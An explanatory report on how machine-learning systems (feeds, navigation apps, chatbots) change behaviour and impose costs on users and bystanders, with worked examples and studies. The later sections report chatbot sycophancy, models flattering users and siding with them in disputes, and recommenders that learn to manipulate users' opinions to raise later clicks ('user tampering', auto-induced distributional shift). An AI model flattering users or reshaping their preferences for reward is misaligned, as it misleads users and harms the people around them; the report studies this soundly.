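# Externalities of behaviour change caused by machine-learning systems: how to measure and govern them

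## What counts as an externality of behaviour change

An externality of behaviour change is a side effect that follows when a system changes what people do. This report covers machine-learning systems, which designers fit to records of past behaviour instead of writing every rule by hand. Video feeds, shopping sites, navigation apps and chatbots all work this way, and they change what people watch and buy, which roads they take and whom they ask for advice. Designers intend some of the consequences but not others, such as a lasting change in a viewer's tastes or heavier traffic past the house of someone who doesn't use the navigation app.

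The phrase "externality of behaviour change" combines a term from economics with one from behavioural science, and the two fit together imperfectly. The mismatch is easier to see once we know what the systems do.

### How a recommender works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. A statistical model uses records of what this user and many others clicked, watched, bought or skipped to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each item. One common method, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who have behaved alike will continue to like similar things, so one person's clicks help determine what strangers see.

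The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation makes a quick, shallow pass over the remaining items, sometimes billions of them, to find promising ones. Ranking assigns each candidate a score that represents the value of showing it to this user at this moment, then sorts the candidates by score. Re-ranking adjusts the order for secondary goals, such as avoiding five posts in a row from one source. A system's ranking policy is the whole rule that turns its information about a user into the next set of items.

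Most of what matters for behaviour happens in the ranking number. On large social platforms it depends mainly on predicted engagement, that is, measured activity such as clicks, watch time or replies. Twitter's algorithm of April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, among them retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A simplified version of such a score is a weighted sum:

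score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Designers choose the weights, which can affect a post's ranking more than the predictions do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X (formerly Twitter) has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. With weights of 27 for a reply and 1 for a like, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.54 = 0.64. A second post with a 30% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply scores 0.30 + 0.135 = 0.435. The first post ranks higher, although the user is three times as likely to like the second. The system records what the user does next, and the cycle of output, behaviour and new training data (a feedback loop) starts again.

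Recommenders use other inputs besides engagement. Writers with long experience of the platforms, several of whom work on policy at Instagram, object in Lawfare that these systems also use the freshness of a post and users' answers to surveys. Milli and colleagues agree that many platforms include predicted survey answers in their rankings, but they call the current use of such signals minimal. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that the system X announced in January 2026 ranks everything by predicted probabilities of engagement. In August, according to Pensler in *Auf GitHub*, X published the core code that retrieves, orders and filters posts, so outsiders can now check some of this themselves.

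These systems would not be worth running if people behaved the same without them. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, says that an algorithm that left its users' behaviour unchanged would be ineffective. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed than with a chronological one. Evidence that a recommender changes behaviour is therefore unsurprising and does not establish harm. An assessor has to ask what else changes along with that behaviour, and for whom.

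### Externality and internality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside an exchange and isn't reflected in the price. Suppose a bar stays open until three in the morning. The owner and the drinkers agree on a price that suits them both, but the family upstairs loses sleep. The price of the beer doesn't reflect the lost sleep, so neither the owner nor the drinkers have a financial reason to take it into account. In *What Are Externalities?*, Helbling (2010) counts such effects among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy.

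Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe a less familiar externality in *Recognising the importance of preference change*: "An externality of behavior change is preference change." They argue that recommenders change what people do, and that people often acquire a taste for an activity by doing it, so behaviour shapes preferences as well as the other way round. (A causal diagram in the paper adds the roles of skill and environment.) A company that aims only at clicks, purchases or time on the site will therefore change its users' preferences too, whether or not anyone there intends it. The argument is directed at practitioners of behaviour change, who often defend their work on the ground that they influence conduct without forcing or forbidding any option. That defence does not cover a change in what people want.

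The paper calls for research and contains no experiment of its own. It argues that preference change is likely to accompany behaviour change in general, but it does not show that a particular feed has changed anyone's preferences.

An economist would not call a shift in a user's tastes an externality, because the user is a party to the exchange, not a bystander. The usual term is internality, which Lusk (2020) explains as what arises when people ignore the cost of a present action to their future selves. Lusk's example is sugary drinks. A drinker's illness is an internality. If the illness also adds to the cost of public health insurance, taxpayers bear an externality, though Lusk doubts that this case is as clear as people presume. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) worked out how to set a soda tax when both occur.

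A reference sheet from Claremont McKenna College defines the internality as the true benefit of one more unit minus the benefit that the consumer perceives. Suppose a viewer, when choosing, values another hour of videos at three dollars, but the hour is really worth one dollar to them. The internality is minus two dollars. The tax that corrects it equals the gap between perceived and true benefit at the quantity the viewer would choose if they perceived the true benefit.

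Preference change disrupts this scheme because the calculation needs a true benefit to compare with, and a feed that alters tastes also alters that benefit. After a year of watching, the same viewer may sincerely value the hour at three dollars. The internality is then zero by the viewer's later valuation but as large as ever by the earlier one. The calculation gives no basis for choosing between these valuations, though people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which preferences to have, may help.

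The OECD guest post uses "externality" for any change of behaviour or preference that people do not want. This looser usage has some merit, because the harm does lie outside the quantity that the system maximises. But it groups harm to users, such as an evening they regret, with harm to other people, such as a stranger's lost sleep, and the two call for different treatment.

Consent is one reason to distinguish effects on users from effects on other people. A platform can ask its users to accept a personalised feed, and they can refuse. Residents of a side street get no such choice about whether a navigation app sends commuters past their doors. Users can also leave by deleting the app, while the residents would have to move house. But these options protect users less than they seem to, because users consent before the system changes them, and leaving may not undo the change. Nature Asia's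 *Social sciences* (2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 X users which suggests that switching on the algorithmic feed may shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the effect persists after people return to a chronological feed.

Internalities and externalities also call for different remedies. Better information, a time limit or a control over the feed may be enough against an internality, because users have their own reasons to adopt them. These remedies do little against an externality. A driver who knows how much noise the short cut causes still saves four minutes by taking it, so a charge, rule or liability is needed to give the driver a reason to avoid it. The case for public intervention is also stronger when others suffer. Public Citizen's *Galle Paper* reproduces an abstract by Brian Galle of Georgetown, which describes harm to others as a standard justification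 for intervention and harm to self as a disputed one. Critics doubt that governments know enough to correct how people treat themselves, and fear that intervention would distort the market for self-help. Galle replies that these critics overlook well-established tools for regulating externalities.

From here on, "externality" alone means a cost or benefit to people other than the user, "internality" means one to the user's later self, and "externality of behaviour change" covers both. An assessment should include both kinds of effect and state which kind each entry is.

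### Revealed and stated preference

Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, reflective or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. This separates preferences, which represent how the world ought to be, from beliefs, which represent how it is. The definition is so broad, covering even habits and emotional reactions, that almost any behaviour a system makes habitual counts as a preference change. This makes the claim that behaviour change brings preference change easier to defend but less informative. An assessor who reports a preference shift should say whether the user has come to like something more or has merely got used to doing it.

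Nobody observes a preference directly. A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour, and a stated preference is what people report when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) uses the terms this way for social media. Stated preferences can mislead because people do not always answer honestly and the wording of a question can sway them. Inferring preferences from behaviour has a more fundamental problem. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observation alone cannot establish both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may love scrolling and be acting sensibly, or may hate it and be failing to stop. The behaviour is identical in both cases, and only a further assumption about how people ought to choose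 can distinguish them.

When a user writes an angry reply to a post from a politician they detest, the scoring rule treats the reply as a strong sign of interest. The feed then shows the user more such posts, which they may not want. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and scored the posts for 19 basic human values, such as tradition or caring. They then compared each user's own ranking of those values with the ranking implicit in the feed, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). Posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow agreed moderately with their values (0.30), but the ones the algorithm promoted from among those posts disagreed slightly with them (−0.15).

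Likes and reposts fitted users' values fairly well, with averages between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies hardly fitted at all, averaging 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, but the scoring rule weighted them heavily. The reply averages come from only about 65 replies, in a sample of 961 engagement events from 149 people, and the study did not test causally whether replies pull the feed away from users' values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a statement by X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, that angry replies had indeed caused people to see more of what angered them. He added that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, and that this had cut the provocative material by an order of magnitude. The figures from 2024 therefore describe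 a weighting that X no longer uses.

The gap also appears outside replies. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets and found that they did not prefer the political tweets the engagement-based algorithm had picked for them. It is harder to say how common such gaps are among users in general. Kim and colleagues, for instance, interviewed 20 young adults about the low-quality posts they engage with but do not endorse, and deliberately excluded people who showed no gap.

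A click that conflicts with a reader's stated preference is not necessarily a mistake. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations for what people actually want with recommendations for what they would ideally want. Its findings suggest that a reader who is recommended a sensational opinion piece is more likely to read it, and will enjoy it more, than an even-handed report, but will think the time less well spent and be less inclined to come back. Both the enjoyment and the judgement about time spent are real. A rise in clicks is therefore evidence of changed behaviour, but showing that preferences have changed requires a second kind of measurement.

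### Sorting the effects

*A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles on social media, online retail, urban mapping and generative AI. It classifies outcomes by the level at which researchers measure them: the individual, the item, the model or the whole system. This suits a scientist choosing a method but is less useful to an assessor, because "the whole system" can mean the other users, the neighbours or everyone who breathes the air. The table below instead sorts effects by who bears them. Its columns show what the system has changed in the user, and each cell gives an example of how that change might reach the person in the row. "Skill" covers both mental abilities, such as attention, and physical ones.

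| Who bears it | Behaviour | Preference | Belief | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user later (internality) | Lost sleep after late scrolling | A taste for angry posts that the user regrets | A political opinion that outlasts the feed | Trouble finding the way without the app |
| Other users | Hostile replies under their posts | Recommendations fitted to the user's new tastes | Rumours that the user passes on | Poorer advice in a shared forum |
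| Non-users | Through traffic on a quiet street | Less time with a partner who prefers the feed | Distrust from a user with a new prejudice | A ride with a driver who is lost when the signal fails |
| Producers of content | Less attention for civil posts than for insults | Falling demand for long articles | Lost trust in accurate reporters | Readers who cannot follow a long argument |
| The public | More carbon emissions from rerouted cars | Less interest in local elections | Voters with a false picture of the other party | Too few people who can do a job when software fails |

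Most of these entries are possibilities to look for, not established effects. A few have some support. The X study provides some evidence on lasting political opinions, and Pappalardo and colleagues list higher emissions among the possible effects of recommenders. Among producers, American politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Any cell may also hold a benefit. For example, a navigation app that spreads traffic well shortens journeys for people who do not use it.

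The row for other users is a mixed case. They are outside the exchange between this user and the platform, so harm to them is an externality, but they are also customers, and a platform that drives them away loses money. The platform therefore has a commercial reason to limit harm to them, and no comparable reason to limit harm to non-users. A single change can also belong in several rows. For example, a habit of hostile replying can spoil both the user's own evenings and other people's. An assessor should count the harm to each, but should not count the same spoiled evening under both behaviour and preference.

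### The order of an assessment

The assessor first lists the possible effects and the people who bear them, because a company's own figures usually cover only its users. The assessor then explains how the system would cause each effect, because people who change their minds while using an app may have done so for some other reason. Forecasting belongs before launch, while the design is still easy to change and the system has not yet altered anyone's tastes. Once people are using the system, the assessor can measure the effects that were forecast. Whether a shift is harmful, harmless or welcome is a separate question that cannot be judged from its size alone. The operator can remove some harmful shifts by redesigning the system. Regulation comes last, for harms that the operator has no reason of its own to reduce.

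## Listing who is affected: navigation apps, chatbots and spillovers

To list the people a system affects, an assessor names a behaviour that the system changes and asks who else is affected when users do more of it. Navigation apps are a good first case because the effect is physical. When an app sends drivers down a different road, the people who live there get more traffic.

### A side street with 500 extra cars

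Suppose 1,000 drivers make the same trip every morning. The highway takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it, so each extra car slows every other car by a hundredth of a minute. A side street takes 15 minutes however many cars use it, but the drivers don't know about it, so all 1,000 take the highway and each trip lasts 10 + 1,000/100 = 20 minutes.

An app now shows drivers the side street. They switch to the street until 500 have left the highway, which then takes 10 + 500/100 = 15 minutes, the same as the street. Every driver saves 5 minutes, for a total of 5,000 minutes. The 500 who stay on the highway save as much time as those who leave it, even if they have never installed the app.

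Suppose the noise, danger and dirt from each car harm the residents of the side street, taken together, as much as losing c minutes would harm a driver. With 500 cars, the residents lose the equivalent of 500c minutes. The change is a net loss when 500c is more than 5,000, which means c is more than 10.

That threshold is an average, and the gain varies from car to car. The first driver to leave saves 5 minutes and saves the other 999 drivers about 10 minutes in total, for a combined gain of 15 minutes. The 500th saves almost no time personally and saves those still on the highway about 5 minutes in total. If c is 8, the early diversions are worth having and the late ones are not, so the best number of cars to divert is 350, which an assessor who compares only "app" with "no app" will miss.

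Leaving the residents out can also mean that the "best" outcome puts more traffic on their street. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* explains that transport engineers use the term "price of anarchy" for the gap between what happens when all drivers selfishly pick their fastest route and the best outcome for society. In the example, selfish choices put 500 cars on the side street, and total travel time is 15,000 minutes. If "society" means only the drivers, the best outcome has 750 cars there, which lowers the total to 14,375 minutes but sends another 250 cars past the houses.

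The example also leaves out the people who live beside the highway, where 500 fewer cars now pass. If each car does them harm equivalent to h lost minutes, the diversion is a net loss only when c is greater than h + 10.

### Four navigation providers in three cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, because nobody can run a whole city with and without navigation apps on the same morning. They took the pattern of trips from GPS records of private cars and requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In each run, a random share of drivers, from none to all in steps of 10%, followed one service's routes. The rest took an imperfect version of the fastest route, to represent people finding their own way. The team repeated every run ten times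 and measured carbon dioxide per vehicle and route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car uses.

| City | Fall in route diversity if everyone uses a service | CO2 in light traffic if everyone uses a service | CO2 in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 2.2–5.0% lower | Largest saving at 70–80% adoption, smaller beyond that |
| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 6.6–11.1% lower | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; savings with Mapbox and Bing peak at about 12%, at 60–70% adoption |
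| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | From 3.7% lower to 2.4% higher, depending on the service | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service; with Bing, later up to 9.1% above the level without apps |

In heavy traffic, then, the first users reduce emissions, while later users reduce them by less, make no difference or undo the saving. TomTom's eco-routing, which trades travel time against fuel, showed the same pattern as the other services. A route that keeps one car's emissions low may not do so when every driver takes it. Cornacchia and colleagues also cite a simulation by Google Maps for Salt Lake City, in which its routing cut travel time by 6.5% and CO2 by 1.7%. Before relying on such figures, an assessor should ask what share of drivers used the app and how congested the roads were.

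A further test on an artificial grid of streets helps explain the pattern. With a single stream of cars, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the routes became less diverse. When a second stream crossed the first, the savings levelled off. Crowding onto fewer roads seems to limit the savings where the streams meet.

The simulated traffic moved mostly towards highways and large arterial roads, the opposite of the side-street example. These roads make up only about 6% of the network, but between no adoption and full adoption their share of emissions rose from 17.6% to 36.3% in Florence, from 9.9% to 26.4% in Milan and from 26.0% to 33.7% in Rome. Noise and other pollutants in the model rose and fell almost exactly with CO2, so people living near these roads belong on the list too.

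Yet mayors complain about traffic on small roads. The mayors and the simulation can both be right, because the simulation left out the situation the mayors describe. The team requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic rather than live conditions. Waze was absent because it had no public interface for such requests. Alexandre Bayen's group at Berkeley did simulate a freeway after an accident. According to Route Fifty, when 20% of drivers used routing apps, queues at the exits slowed the freeway further, and the side streets and their junctions jammed as well. Bayen cautioned in 2018 that nobody had established whether the apps help or harm a road network as a whole.

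Another weakness of the Italian study is how it models drivers without apps. The simulation multiplied their expected time on each road segment by a random factor between one and five, so some may have taken small roads that a real commuter would never try. That could exaggerate how much the apps shift traffic onto big roads, although the results were consistent when Cornacchia and colleagues changed the upper limit to three or seven.

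### What towns and states tried

Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people in western France, lies near an expressway that often jams. Its mayor says in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* that navigation apps send cars and lorries through the town centre as soon as delays appear. The previous mayor had commissioned road repairs and traffic-calming works and threatened to ban heavy goods vehicles, but the traffic kept coming. The town hall also tried to contact some of the app companies, without success.

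Other French towns have cut the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, built chicanes or set weight limits. These measures can work because the app eventually stops recommending a street when measured speeds there fall. But residents also have to drive more slowly, and the diverted traffic moves to other streets. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some municipalities worry about pushing traffic into the next town, whose residents would then belong on the list of people affected. A few American cities have banned non-resident traffic entirely, which adds outsiders with a good reason to be there, such as a nurse on a home visit, to the list.

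Errors in a navigation app's map sometimes cause congestion. The mayor of Rungis, near Paris, phoned a volunteer map editor for Waze about a crossroads that jammed every morning. They found that the map misclassified several streets and did not account for a new bypass. Six months into their cooperation, a councillor reported that some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw none. Traffic counts from before and after would have been better evidence than opinions. Waze has a data-sharing programme for local governments, but the same councillor doubted that a town as small as Rungis could spare the staff to use it fully.

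France adopted a general rule through a law of August 2021 and a decree of 3 August 2022, which required navigation services to try to avoid heavy use of secondary roads. A local authority could classify a road as secondary, the national mapping institute would record this in a public database, and the apps would have to take the database into account. The duty lapsed during closures, accidents, roadworks, temporary traffic measures and bad weather on the main network, so side streets had no protection at some of the times when they would need it most.

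The decree also required the services to show the greenhouse gases and air pollutants from each suggested route, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022). The eco-routing result suggests that these labels have limits, because a figure for one trip leaves out the combined effect of thousands of drivers choosing the same route.

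In May 2023 Potier, a member of the National Assembly, complained in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation* that the apps still chose the shortest or fastest route, sending drivers past schools and clinics and down narrow streets. The minister replied that October that the tool towns would use to edit the database was still a project. Pujol (2026) reports in *Non, Waze et Google Maps ne sont pas obligés de vous faire* that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the decree about a year after its adoption, at the request of Coyote, a French maker of driving aids. The episode therefore gives little evidence on whether classifying roads protects residents.

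Towns also lack the app companies' data on where through traffic comes from. A French draft decree of 2024, the Ministère du partenariat avec les territoires et de la décentralisation's *Décret relatif aux conditions d'application de l'article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, would let local transport authorities request anonymised records of position, speed and time, but only those they need for certain purposes. These purposes are mainly to promote alternatives to the private car, and do not obviously include protecting a side street from commuters.

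### Chatbots that take the user's side

People ask chatbots for advice about quarrels, and the advice affects someone who takes no part in the conversation. That person may be close to the user, such as a sister, whereas the outsiders affected by navigation apps are usually strangers.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put 11,587 requests to 11 language models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum judged the writer to be in the wrong every time, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The study included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, which newer models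 have since overtaken, so these rates may not hold for today's chatbots.

The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-rated human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home if there are no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins regrettable. The list of those affected should include whoever has to take the bag down.

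The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to flatter them or not to. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table gives the average difference the flattering version made to these ratings.

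| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The live chat comes closest to ordinary use. Its effect on willingness to repair is about a third of the effect in the first experiment, but still clearly different from zero (95% confidence interval −0.75 to −0.22). Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on either rating. After a critical reply, 75% of the letters that participants wrote to the other person apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. A possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often.

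These results show that a conversation can change what a user intends to do to somebody else, but not how much of the change is due to flattery. The flattering chatbot was compared with one that disapproved of the user's conduct. There was no neutral version, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more conciliatory than they would have been without any advice. In the live chat, no outsider had judged who was in the wrong, so some of the missing apologies may not have been owed. Nobody asked the other people in these conflicts what happened next. To measure the harm to them, a researcher would have to find them, or at least ask the users some weeks later whether they had reconciled.

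Users rated the flattering version's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues point out that a company that trains its chatbot on such ratings has a reason to keep the flattery. The ratings come only from users, so they don't include the sister's view.

### When one change leads to another

The systems directly affect drivers' routes and users' apologies. They can also cause behavioural spillovers, in which a change in a person's behaviour in one setting alters what they do in another. A spillover can reinforce the original change or counteract it. Someone who starts cycling to work because of an app may also begin to walk to the shops, or may feel entitled to a weekend flight.

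The second possibility is an example of moral licensing, in which people feel freer to do something worse after doing something good. In an experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had first had the chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013) found some evidence of moral licensing outside the laboratory. They gave residents of an apartment complex weekly feedback on their water use, and the residents used 6.0% less water than a control group but 5.6% more electricity.

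The evidence overall is weaker than these examples suggest. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this bias, one method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave about zero. Licensing probably happens to some people in some circumstances, but an assessor has no good reason to assume it follows whenever a system gets people to behave better.

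The link is even more speculative for chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest in an earlier version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that unearned approval may give users an illusory sense of "credentialing", the idea behind Monin and Miller's experiment. But they measured attitudes to the dispute the user had just discussed. A test of spillover would have to look at a different relationship, for example whether a user is harsher with a colleague after the chatbot praises them for standing up to a sister.

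An assessor can list a suspected spillover as long as they mark it as a conjecture and name the second behaviour to measure. They should not subtract it from a measured benefit, because anyone who dislikes a safety feature could then cancel out its results with a guess about licensing.

### A checklist

1. Describe the changed behaviour concretely, such as "500 more cars on this street between seven and nine".
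2. Go to where it happens, and write down who lives, works or passes there.
3. Find out where the behaviour used to happen, and add the people who are now better off.
4. Read a sample of what users ask the system, and note every other person who appears in it.
5. Redo the list for 10%, 50% and 90% adoption, since effects can change direction as a system spreads.
6. Redo it for a bad day, such as one with an accident on the main road.
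7. For each remedy under discussion, ask where it would push the behaviour next.
8. Enter spillovers separately, with the evidence for each.
9. Beside each group, note whether its members have an account and who, if anyone, records what happens to them.

The people most often left out are those without an account. They are missing from a company's own figures, and its experiments usually compare some users with others. Cornacchia and colleagues note that even if a navigation company ran a controlled trial on real roads, it would observe only part of the traffic and miss how non-users moved. The same gap exists for the family of someone who is always on social media, or the other person in a quarrel that a chatbot has helped to prolong. Information about these people has to come from other sources. For a side street, the council's complaints file and a week of traffic counts would be a reasonable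 start.

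## Finding out why the system changes behaviour

Suppose the users of a video app watch forty minutes more each evening than they did a year ago. If the cause is that the next video now starts automatically, the company can turn that feature off, and most of the increase should disappear. If users have come to like the videos more, turning it off will have much less effect. If the company trains its ranking policy to bring people back next month, the policy may keep shaping their tastes for as long as that remains the target. Watch time is the same in all three cases, so an assessor has to find out how the system works and how the company trains it.

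### From habit to taste

The causal diagram by Franklin and colleagues connects preference, behaviour, capability (a person's mental and physical skills) and choice architecture (the features of an environment that influence what people choose). Behaviour affects the other three, and each of them affects behaviour. Choice architecture also directly affects preference and capability, and capability affects preference.

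Suppose someone who used to read novels in the evening now watches short videos. Choice architecture changes the behaviour first, because the next clip starts unless the viewer stops it. Watching each clip then changes the choice architecture by altering what the app offers next, and it may also give the viewer a taste for the clips. The viewer also gets less practice with long texts, so reading becomes harder. Franklin and colleagues cite research showing that people on average prefer activities they find easy, so the lost skill may put the viewer off novels even if the videos give no more pleasure than before. The environment can also affect taste directly, for instance by showing how many other people liked a clip.

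Turning off autoplay addresses only the first of these steps. Practice would help with the lost skill, but neither remedy does much about an acquired taste. The diagram draws on separate studies of each link and doesn't estimate how strong the links are, so it helps an assessor list possible paths but not rank them. The company can narrow the list by turning autoplay off for some users. If their viewing soon falls to its old level, the environment caused most of the increase. If it stays high, a skill or a preference has probably changed.

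### A feedback loop in three rounds

A feed can become narrow even when nobody designed it to. Suppose an app shows a user 100 videos per round, each about boxing or gardening. The user slightly prefers boxing and clicks on 30% of the boxing videos and 20% of the gardening ones. After each round the app retrains, and each topic's share of the clicks becomes its share of the next feed. The first feed has 50 videos on each topic, so the user clicks on 15 boxing videos and 10 gardening videos. Boxing therefore has 60% of the clicks and gets 60 of the next 100 places.

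The table shows two ways the example could continue. In the first, the user's taste doesn't change. In the second, each round with a mostly-boxing feed raises the click rate for boxing by five percentage points and lowers the rate for gardening by five.

| Round | Boxing videos shown, fixed taste | Clicks (boxing, gardening) | Boxing videos shown, shifting taste | Clicks (boxing, gardening) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
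| 1 | 50 | 15, 10 | 50 | 15, 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 18, 8 | 60 | 18, 8 |
| 3 | 69 | 21, 6 | 69 | 24, 5 |
| Next feed | 77 | | 84 | |

Boxing fills 77 places in the feed even though the user likes it no more than at the start. The app counts clicks without allowing for how often it showed each topic, so the topics it showed more often yesterday get inflated estimates today. Correcting that mistake would not make the feed more varied, because an app that had the true click rates and maximised only the next click would show only boxing from the second round on.

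A narrow feed is therefore poor evidence that the user's taste has changed. To tell the two versions apart, the assessor needs the click rate for each topic, preferably from a small part of the feed that the app fills at random. The company would see an improvement in both versions, because total clicks rise from 25 to 27 in one and from 25 to 29 in the other.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses this kind of loop mathematically. The recommender in the model is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that divides its recommendations between items it predicts will do well (exploitation) and trials that gather information (exploration). The algorithm assumed that users' tastes stay fixed, but in the model they drifted towards whatever it recommended. Algorithms that exploited more could polarise users' preferences. Under some conditions, the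 algorithm learned what users liked despite its false assumption.

The model assumes that users' tastes drift towards what is recommended. Real feeds do sometimes narrow. Lankireddy and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2014), who found that a film recommender offered its users a narrower range over time. The users who followed the recommendations had a positive experience, so a feedback loop isn't necessarily harmful. When it is harmful, the natural remedy is more exploration, because the training target doesn't reward changing users' tastes.

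### Rewards that arrive later

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the most reward. Training can also count rewards that come many steps later, so it may favour an action that brings little reward now but increases later rewards.

Suppose a news recommender has 30 articles to show a left-leaning user, who clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles bring 12 clicks on average. Now suppose right-wing articles provoke this user into reading more from the left, and eight of them raise the click rate for left-wing articles to 75%. Eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones then bring 0.8 + 16.5 = 17.3 clicks. A system that maximises only the next click will not find this plan, because each right-wing article brings 0.3 fewer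 clicks on average than a left-wing one. A system that maximises the total over all 30 articles can find it. The extra clicks come from making the user easier to satisfy, and the system serves the user's original taste no better than before.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a system's incoming data that the system itself has caused. A recommender, for example, may change who uses the service or what existing users click on. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own incoming data by preventing crashes.

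Krueger and colleagues studied when training begins to exploit such shifts. In one test, a program chose repeatedly between two moves, one of which gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. The program was set to count only the immediate reward, so it should always have taken the half point. With ordinary training, it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often gave up the half point to avoid the later loss, although the reward was the same.

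The same team built a toy news recommender in which users grew more interested in whatever topic it put at the top, and used the service more or less often depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate; at lower accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase drift while the stated target stays the same. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built drift into the simulation, so the experiment does not show that real readers would change.

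An assessor should therefore ask how a company chooses between versions of its system. If the company trains each version on the next click but keeps whichever does best in a month-long trial, the selection may favour effects that take a month to improve the results.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a news recommender much like the one in the example. The paper uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing people's opinions to raise later engagement. Its definition compares the system's learned policy with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Under the paper's definition, the system is exploiting user tampering if the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation.

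Their recommender made 30 choices among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles for each of five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left to strongly right. It learned a plan with three phases. With a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter testing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it recommended mainly right-wing articles, which strengthened the user's left-wing leaning, and in the second half it got clicks by recommending mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave suitable articles to the centrist user, whose tastes the articles could not change. It followed the same phases with new users who were not in its training.

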